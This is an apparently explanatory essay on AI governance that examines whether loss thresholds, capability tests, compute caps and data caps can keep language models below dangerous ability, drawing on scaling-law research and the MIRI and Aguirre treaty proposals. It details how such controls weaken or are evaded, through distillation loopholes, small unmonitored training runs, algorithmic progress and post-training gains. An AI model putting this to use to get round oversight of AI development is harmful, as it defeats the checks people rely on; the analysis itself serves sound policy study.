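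A model can reach human-level loss while remaining weak because much of text prediction has little to do with thinking. A small model can gain an advantage over humans at prediction by tracking patterns in word choice and punctuation that no reader would care about.

A model can also get ahead of people through memory. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, an open model, trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Many readers can't complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model that has retained the fact can predict "Tupelo" with very little loss. Models also keep an exact record of the current passage, so when a stretch of text repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, which people can't do. A model may therefore match a person's overall loss while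 reasoning far worse, because its recall is far better.

Using more skilled people to set the human-level loss wouldn't fix the rule. One of the researchers guessed that even if token prediction became a competitive sport, the best players would still do worse than GPT-3, which is much weaker than the systems people now use at work. A developer could aim for a loss well below the human one, but the comparison with people would then provide no assurance, and the developer would need another reason to think a model with that loss is safe.

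### What an average can hide

A threshold on loss could provide that assurance only if dangerous abilities showed up in the loss. The fact about boiling water in the rice example barely moved the average, and a rarer ability moves it even less. Suppose one token in 10,000 takes a hard deduction to predict, such as the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, and a model that can't make the deduction has a loss of 6.9 nats on it. If the model then learns to make it with certainty, the loss on those tokens falls to zero, and the average loss falls by

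$$\frac{6.9}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0007 \text{ nats}$$

No practical stopping rule would detect a 0.0007-nat drop in loss. When Shlegeris and colleagues measured the perplexity of GPT-Neo-125M on 1,024 passages from its training dataset, the uncertainty was about 7%, equivalent to 0.07 nats of loss, or a hundred times the drop. More text would narrow the uncertainty, but even an exact measurement couldn't show whether the drop came from a new deductive ability or from slightly better prediction of commas.

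Experiments on real training runs suggest that this happens often. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden improvements at different times. To find these improvements, they break down each change in the loss by example and by the direction in which the model's weights moved, then group examples that improved together.

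*Hidden Breakthroughs* tested its method on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of each digit in the answer. Grouping them by direction as well also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the loss on individual examples had hidden. The method found interpretable groups in English text too. The paper doesn't show that anything as complex as planning arrives in this way, but averaging can hide even a simple ability. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already suggested that a smooth curve can hide many transitions. In its experiments, a model learned word patterns of different lengths one after another while its validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) declined gradually.

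### How closely ability follows loss

Across sets of tasks, loss is a better guide to ability than this might suggest. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same text, tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and basic design, and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese.

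Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight test sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

This is the best evidence for a loss-based stopping rule. A developer using exactly this recipe could stop at 2.3 nats and get a model that answers trivia questions but fails exams. But the developer would know where to stop only because somebody had already trained past that point. The flat scores above 2.2 nats gave no sign of the threshold, and Du and colleagues don't claim to know whether there are more at lower losses.

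The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to a different training recipe, because loss depends on the text and the tokeniser. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly measures loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of how a tokeniser divides the text. In that paper, models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on a single curve relating validation loss to performance.

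Other recent work has found exceptions, where a model with lower loss did worse on tasks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a standard network design had a slightly lower training loss than a new design at one setting but did worse on tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models with lower loss did worse than others after later tuning on reasoning problems. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model. Lower loss went with better average accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss wasn't the most accurate. A difference of 0.05 nats corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and scores on individual tests were too noisy to rank the models finely.

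These findings are reasonably consistent. A large fall in loss reliably improves average performance, while among models with nearly equal losses, design and training settings can determine which performs better. But a safety rule has to account for particular abilities, which are harder to predict than the average.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain part of the difficulty. They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests and tracked each step of scoring, from the raw probability of the right answer to the final mark. On one set of science questions, their main example, the log probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled those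 probabilities to add up to 1, the correlation was that strong for only 40% of questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Forecasting whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly requires forecasting the probability it gives to every wrong option as well as the right one. Suppose more training raises a model's probability for the right option from 2% to 4%, but also raises its probability for one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The model has improved at predicting the right answer, but it now gets the question wrong.

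Loss can also mislead when a model gets many attempts at a problem. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N, a procedure that draws N answers from a model and keeps the best according to some check. Its success depends on coverage, meaning whether the model gives good answers enough probability to turn up within N draws, and average loss doesn't show this.

In a hypothetical example, model A gives the correct answer a 2% chance on every problem, while model B gives it a 90% chance on four-fifths of the problems and a one-in-a-million chance on the rest. B has the lower average loss on correct answers (2.8 nats against 3.9) and solves more problems with one attempt (72% against 2%). But with 200 attempts per problem, A solves 98% and B still solves only about 80%.

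In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph reasoning task, a model kept fitting the training data better while its coverage sometimes got worse. The task was small and artificial, but it shows that stopping earlier doesn't always produce a weaker system. A model stopped at a higher loss could solve more problems than one trained further, given enough attempts and a reliable way to check them, such as a proof checker.

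### Stopping on tests instead

An obvious fix is to test for the abilities that matter and stop training when the model reaches a chosen score. A commenter on the forum post suggested calling a model human-level when a judge can no longer tell long passages of its writing from a person's. This standard would at least allow training to continue past the stage where the model is as incoherent as GPT-2. But a model could pass as an ordinary writer while having far more knowledge than any writer, as the earlier example of the predictor that imitates a bad speller shows, so a safety rule needs tests of specific dangerous abilities.

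Models are better at some subjects than others, so it matters how the stopping rule combines test scores. For example, a rule might test ten subjects and stop training when the average score reaches 70. A model that scores 60 in nine subjects and 100 in the tenth averages 64, so training continues even if the tenth is pathogen design. If the rule instead stops training when any score reaches 70, it will probably stop because of trivia, since models overtake people early at recall. The sensible rule counts only dangerous subjects and stops training when the model reaches the threshold set for any one of them. How much useful ability the model can gain before then depends on how closely useful and dangerous abilities are connected.

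Somebody also has to think of each danger and write a test for it. Even a well-chosen test can miss an ability if the model is prompted in the wrong way. Du and colleagues recall that people thought language models couldn't solve school mathematics problems like the ones in their study until researchers prompted the models to write out their reasoning step by step. A tripwire that prompted for the answer alone could have missed the ability. A test that allowed one attempt would also fail to catch the made-up Model A, which gets 2% with one attempt and 98% with 200. These tests measure elicited capability, but a rule about what the model could be made to do depends on latent capability.

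Noise is a more mundane problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) observes that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) to the next, especially in small models. With a strict threshold, a lucky result might therefore stop training too early, and an unlucky one might let training continue after the model has crossed the threshold. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, but it hides a dangerous capability that shows up on only one task, which the tests were supposed to find.

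A better option is to measure the model's loss on the correct answers to dangerous questions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* finds that such losses generally give smoother trends than accuracy, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that they remain informative even when accuracy is close to chance. They could therefore give some warning before a model begins to pass the test. How much warning is uncertain, because Du and colleagues found that their thresholds remained when they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. Those measures were for multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options can obscure progress on the right one, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Nobody seems to have checked whether the loss on correct answers gives enough warning for the abilities that worry safety researchers.

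Warning matters because developers test only at intervals. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives about 70 in a run of 3 trillion. An ability that appears suddenly can be absent at one checkpoint and well developed at the next. If testing reveals it, the developer can delete the newer checkpoint and return to the older one, so late detection need not be a disaster if nobody has released the model or connected it to anything. More frequent testing shortens the interval but takes more resources, and it doesn't help with an ability that no test covers, which the developer would unknowingly carry through every later checkpoint.

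A passing result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, can raise scores on the same exam and mathematics questions without more pretraining. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests after every round of tuning, and set the original threshold low enough to leave room for any capability users add later.

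## Capping training compute and data

A stopping rule based on loss or test scores can apply only after training has produced a model to measure. A developer or government could instead limit the amount of training text or the number of arithmetic operations used in training, known as training compute and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers can estimate both before a run begins.

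A cap on training compute is a proxy for a cap on capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit what the finished system can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

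### From operations to loss

The case for this proxy rests on a regularity called a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens. A short formula described their final loss:

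$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which still can't know what a writer will choose to say next. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about

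$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

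and the compute is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

A cap on parameters fixes the second term, but the third can still shrink. If N stays at 70 billion, the developer can keep adding text until the loss approaches 1.77. Developers already train this way. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. The formula gives a loss of 1.86 for those numbers, though this is only illustrative because Llama 3 used different text and a different tokeniser. A cap on text fixes the third term instead. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85.

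A compute cap limits the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A developer at the cap can still choose the split, but training on more text means using fewer parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Companies often train smaller models for longer because small models cost less to run, but a company that has hit a compute cap has a reason to return to the ratio. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ratio gives a model with about 91 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens.

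With the best split, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

so ten times the compute removes only about 30% of it. For a model like Chinchilla that is 0.07 nats, which is no larger than the measurement uncertainty for GPT-Neo-125M in the previous section. The formula therefore can't tell a regulator much about where to set the cap. It predicts the average loss on either side of a tenfold difference in compute, and the dangerous abilities that might appear in between are exactly what an average loss conceals.

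Even the average is less certain than the formula makes it look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the dots on a published chart. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, which puts Chinchilla at 1.97 nats. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits a set of the original runs below 10²¹ FLOP and gets values of E between 1.89 and 1.91.

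These seemingly minor corrections change the estimate of how much room for improvement is left. The first fit puts Chinchilla about 0.25 nats above the ideal predictor, the second 0.16 and the third 0.12. Predictions far outside the range of the fitted runs are even less reliable. In one such test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of a modified version, though the modified version wasn't more accurate in every comparison.

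### How a fixed cap loosens

The constants in the formula apply to one method of building and training a model. A better method changes them, and a cap on operations doesn't prevent that.

A law that capped training compute at the budget used for Gopher, an earlier model, would have permitted all of Chinchilla's improvement over it. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and did better on a wide range of tests. By the original formula, this new split between parameters and text lowered the loss from 1.99 to 1.94. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the discovery cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four, at the scale of the largest models of the time.

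Effective compute takes such discoveries into account. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the operations, a run of a given size becomes worth a run of twice that size under the old method. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the cap stays at C, the effective compute after t years is

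$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times g^{t}$$

and it has grown tenfold after ln 10 / ln g years.

To measure g, Ho and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few text datasets. They added a yearly improvement factor to the scaling law and fitted it to the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3 times a year. More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 6 times a year, and a MIRI researcher estimated 16 to 60 times.

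| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute grows 10× in | Effective compute grows 100× in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | about 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI researcher, low end | 16× | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI researcher, high end | 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column matters because the MIRI group's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but leave runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. Once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, an unmonitored run can match the best run that the treaty allowed at the start. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

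These estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They left out gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and search, so they probably underestimate how quickly finished systems improve. Their 95% interval for the halving time is also wide, running from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold gain could take from 17 months to nearly four years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a similar doubling time of nine months for image recognition, with an even wider interval.

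Algorithmic efficiency may also not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and amount of training text. The gains also depended on scale. The efficiency gain over ten years is 22,000-fold by one published estimate, but it might be 20-fold for a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP.

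Small runs benefit less from new methods, so the effective compute of people confined to small runs might grow more slowly than the table implies, which would help a cap last. How much more slowly is unclear at 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP, since both are vastly larger than 10¹⁶. But a cap could also seem stable for years and then loosen severalfold because of one paper.

All of these rates come from a world without a cap, where researchers can test ideas at any scale they can afford. A cap would rule out the largest tests. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly. He also cites an investigation of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100s' worth of chips to develop. So a cap would probably slow the search for better methods without ending it, though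 nobody has measured by how much. AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

### Two proposed caps

Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early version of the idea. Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Two proposals from 2025 include specific numbers, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

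The first is the MIRI draft. The second is from *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Aguirre treats as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| | MIRI draft treaty | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
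| Lighter oversight | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP | Registration above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Counts towards the same total as the original training |
| Speed of running a model | No general limit, but inspectors monitor large groups of chips | At most 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Response to better algorithms | Bans on research, and power to lower the cap | Power to lower the cap |

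By the 6ND rule, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft would have banned that training run. Aguirre's cap would allow a run 160 times as large.

The numbers are so far apart because only the MIRI cap, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is meant to keep a system below dangerous generality by itself. They want to stop before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. They chose a threshold slightly below the compute of strong models from mid-2025 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3) to leave a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre set his cap above the compute of any training run at the time, mainly to prevent a runaway towards superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low, so he relies on other measures for that, including strict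 legal liability for developers and a licensing system.

Aguirre also notes that a fixed compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems followed the trend in image recognition, where the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He proposes letting an international agency lower the limit.

Lowering a cap fast enough is hard, though. At a threefold gain per year, the MIRI cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to keep effective compute constant. That is below the level at which monitoring now begins, so inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

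For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

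Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they want to do it because it would slow the growth of effective compute under a fixed cap. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, effective compute would take over 12 years to grow tenfold, rather than two. There is no evidence that a treaty could achieve that. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Detection would also be difficult. A project with eight H100s is below the 16-chip limit at which the draft treaty requires monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

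These caps differ from the compute thresholds that governments have set, which impose duties on developers but don't limit how much compute they use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk. A 2023 executive order in the United States, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms weaken these thresholds too, because developers can train a model of a given ability with less compute and so avoid the duties.

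### Distillation

A cap also has to specify which models' compute counts. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may learn from text that the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The probabilities are especially informative because ordinary text shows only that "altitude" came next, while the probabilities also show how likely each alternative was.

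Suppose a student with 7 billion parameters trains on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's writing. By the 6ND rule, this takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could do it in under eight hours. The teacher's training may have taken ten thousand times as much compute, but the student's developer doesn't have to repeat it.

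A distilled model may not match its teacher, and a small one lacks the capacity for everything a larger one has learned, but it can still retain much of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several models separately, combined their predictions as an ensemble, and distilled the ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size. The distilled model kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling.

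The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts an AI's parameters, and it limits the compute used in that process. For a model distilled from a larger one, this definition leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Aguirre's *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* include that compute in the total. They apply the same rule recursively to any data that an AI helped to prepare, stopping where a human has made a significant change to the input.

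Aguirre's rule closes the loophole in principle, but someone has to decide what counts as a significant change. A developer who collects text from the web may not know which pages a model wrote, or which model wrote them. Applied strictly, the rule could assign a tiny model the compute of every chatbot whose writing ended up in its training data. The rule also excludes trial models that a person looked at and discarded, so a developer could use far more compute than the cap allows to search for the best recipe and count only the model it kept. The MIRI draft does count large searches of this kind if they update a model's parameters.

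The seriousness of the distillation problem depends on how widely the cap applies. If only one company or country caps its training, its developers can distill from stronger models elsewhere. Under a worldwide cap, the strongest teachers would be the models that already existed when it took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have openly released the parameters of many of them, which can't be undone. Distillation could therefore spread existing abilities to many small models, but it wouldn't by itself push the world's best model much beyond its level when the cap took effect.

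### What a compute cap achieves

The most certain benefit of a cap is delay. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models than better algorithms did, so a cap removes the larger of the two causes. Suppose compute would otherwise grow fourfold each year while algorithms improved threefold. Effective compute would then grow twelvefold each year and take 11 months to grow tenfold. With compute capped, it would take 25 months. That delay is worth having mainly if people use it to make AI safer or to agree on something more lasting.

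A cap combined with control of the chips also reduces the number of groups that can reach a given level of ability. The MIRI draft would require every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored building. Anyone outside those buildings could still try to train in secret, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s would take about two years at full speed, and chips rarely run that fast. This protection weakens as methods improve and is gone by the hundredfold point in the table above.

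Compute's clearest advantage over loss and test scores is that it is easier to verify. An operation count doesn't depend on how the examiner prompts the model, as a test score does, and it can be checked through physical hardware. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that AI development relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives any effort at restraint a good deal of leverage. According to *Keep the Future Human*, one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

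Chips could help to enforce the rules. Aguirre proposes giving each chip a secret key for signing messages. An inspector could send a chip a message and time the signed reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. Chips could also block connections to unapproved partners, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Scher and colleagues expect that current chips aren't secure enough for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to visit. They also suggest the simpler precaution of connecting chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

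The draft treaty would leave people with a lot of useful AI, mainly by letting them keep using existing models. It also allows exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But continued use is safe only if those models are safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it wasn't obvious that running existing systems could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They add that once a system can do so, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is harder to verify. The case for a training cap alone therefore depends on adopting it early. Models can also gain ability from compute used while they run and from reinforcement learning after pretraining, neither of which a cap on pretraining counts.

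### Capping the data

Limiting the amount of text appears to be a separate safeguard, and a strong one under the scaling law. With 100 million tokens, the third term of the original formula is about 2.4 nats, so the loss could not fall below about 4.05, however large the model. A model with that loss would have a perplexity of 57 and would be harmless and nearly useless.

The formula assumes that the model is trained on nearly all of its text only once, but developers can repeat text. Hoffmann and colleagues already did so on a small scale, training Chinchilla on its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times on average. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) studied repetition systematically. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. After that, each pass helped less, and eventually more passes were worthless. If four passes over 1.4 trillion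 tokens count as 5.6 trillion new tokens, the original formula's data penalty falls from 0.16 nats to 0.11.

Kim and colleagues later studied how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Their models began to overfit, which means that they fitted the training text at the expense of text they hadn't seen. The researchers countered this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual, and they also averaged the predictions of many models. They estimated that, with 200 million tokens, these methods could match a standard approach trained on about five times as much text. The experiments were small, and the claim that the gain would persist with trillions of tokens is a projection. Still, the results suggest that a data cap, like a compute cap, becomes less restrictive as training methods improve.

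A data cap would also need to count any text that the developer lets the model look up. Hoffmann and colleagues cite work in which a model looked up passages during training, which had roughly the same effect as training on ten times as much text.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, is harder to deal with. Training on text from a stronger model is distillation. Text that the model wrote itself contains no new facts if nobody checks it, but it becomes useful once something sorts good output from bad. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a problem a hundred times, keep the attempts that a program verifies as correct, and train on those. The information about which attempts succeeded wasn't in the original text. The chess models that outplayed their teachers at low temperature suggest another route, which is to record their cleaner games and train the next model on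 them.

A system trained by self-play needs no human examples. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and became stronger than the best existing programs. A cap on human text would not have affected it. Self-play needs an objective score, such as a win or a loss. Nobody has an equivalent for diplomacy or running a company, so AlphaZero is evidence of what a system can do without human data in a narrow subject, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence. Self-play also uses a great deal of compute, so a compute cap would apply to it. The MIRI draft expressly includes self-play in its definition of training.

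People are the best evidence that a learner can become very capable from a small dataset. Oh and Linzen compare Llama 3 with a twelve-year-old, who has experienced at most 100 million words, a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training data. Yet a twelve-year-old can reason about unfamiliar situations, make plans and learn a new game from a short explanation. Scher and colleagues infer from this difference that much more data-efficient algorithms probably exist and that researchers can find them.

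Words are only a small part of what a child learns from. Children also see, touch, try things and get corrected, so the figure of 100 million understates their data. But this extra data can't be the whole explanation, because people who are blind from birth receive far less sensory data than sighted people and are no less intelligent.

A better objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The child's brain comes with useful structure that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, so a fairer comparison would include all the experience of its ancestors. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the text that developers now use, though finding it may have taken an enormous amount of search. The human example therefore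 shows that data-efficient methods are possible, but not that they are within reach, and they might take decades to discover. A data cap protects people only until someone discovers them.

A compute cap might not catch the discovery of a more data-efficient training method either. One pass over 100 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the compute the MIRI draft allows without monitoring. That run would produce a very bad text predictor today, but with a method that learned from each word as efficiently as a child does, it might produce something much more capable without giving inspectors a reason to examine it.

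## What a capped model gains after training

Compute caps limit how much computation goes into training, but people rarely use a model exactly as it was after pretraining. Developers fine-tune it on new examples, let it reason for longer, sample many answers and keep the best one, or connect it to a search engine. Most of these additions require little or no training compute, so a cap high enough to permit a useful model will usually permit them too.

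### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the benefit of such additions in training compute, the same unit as a compute cap. If a model trained with compute C scores 60 on a test with an addition, and a model of the same kind would need compute C′ to score 60 without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the addition raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

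"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques applied to models after training, using numbers from published papers rather than new experiments. Most of the techniques raised scores on the relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

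The scale can mislead because, when extra training barely improves a score, anything that does improve it looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training. For one set of hard mathematics problems, a fitted curve put the gain from fine-tuning and voting among many answers at 1.2 million times as much training, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The estimates may also be inflated because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. For some tools, such as a browser, the ratio is meaningless, because no amount of training lets a model without one read today's news. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude for particular tasks.

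### Further training

The most important recent addition is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in its successful attempts, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

OpenAI used this method for o1 (2024), the first "reasoning model". Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that o1's likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed about nine times the pretraining compute to match it on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across three tests and two companies' models, the gains were mostly equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, while the reasoning models probably took less than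 20% more training compute. Reasoning training and longer thinking during use contributed about equally, so each would account for roughly threefold of a tenfold gain. That split comes from Anthropic's models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

The effect was large enough that GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final training run than the weaker GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because developers were expanding post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute.

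A cap can count this further training, and the MIRI draft treaty limits it separately to 10²³ FLOP. But fine-tuning that takes 1% of the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run uses only 10²² FLOP, a tenth of that limit. The limit would block reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute as for pretraining. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts that reinforcement learning at around 10²⁶ FLOP and notes that it doesn't seem to have improved performance much. If that is typical, a cap on post-training blocks the compute-heavy training that adds little capability but still permits the small fine-tuning runs that add a lot.

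The gains vary by task. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and scores for fiction writing barely moved. Mathematics and programming benefit most, probably because their answers are easy to check. Some dangerous skills are also easy to check. A program can immediately detect whether an attempt to break into a test computer worked, whereas checking a pathogen design takes a laboratory.

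### More computation per answer

More computation at inference, when a trained model is run, can make the model more capable without changing its parameters. When a model reasons in writing, each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can solve some problems in twenty steps that it couldn't solve in one. It can also produce many separate answers, from which a checker chooses one.

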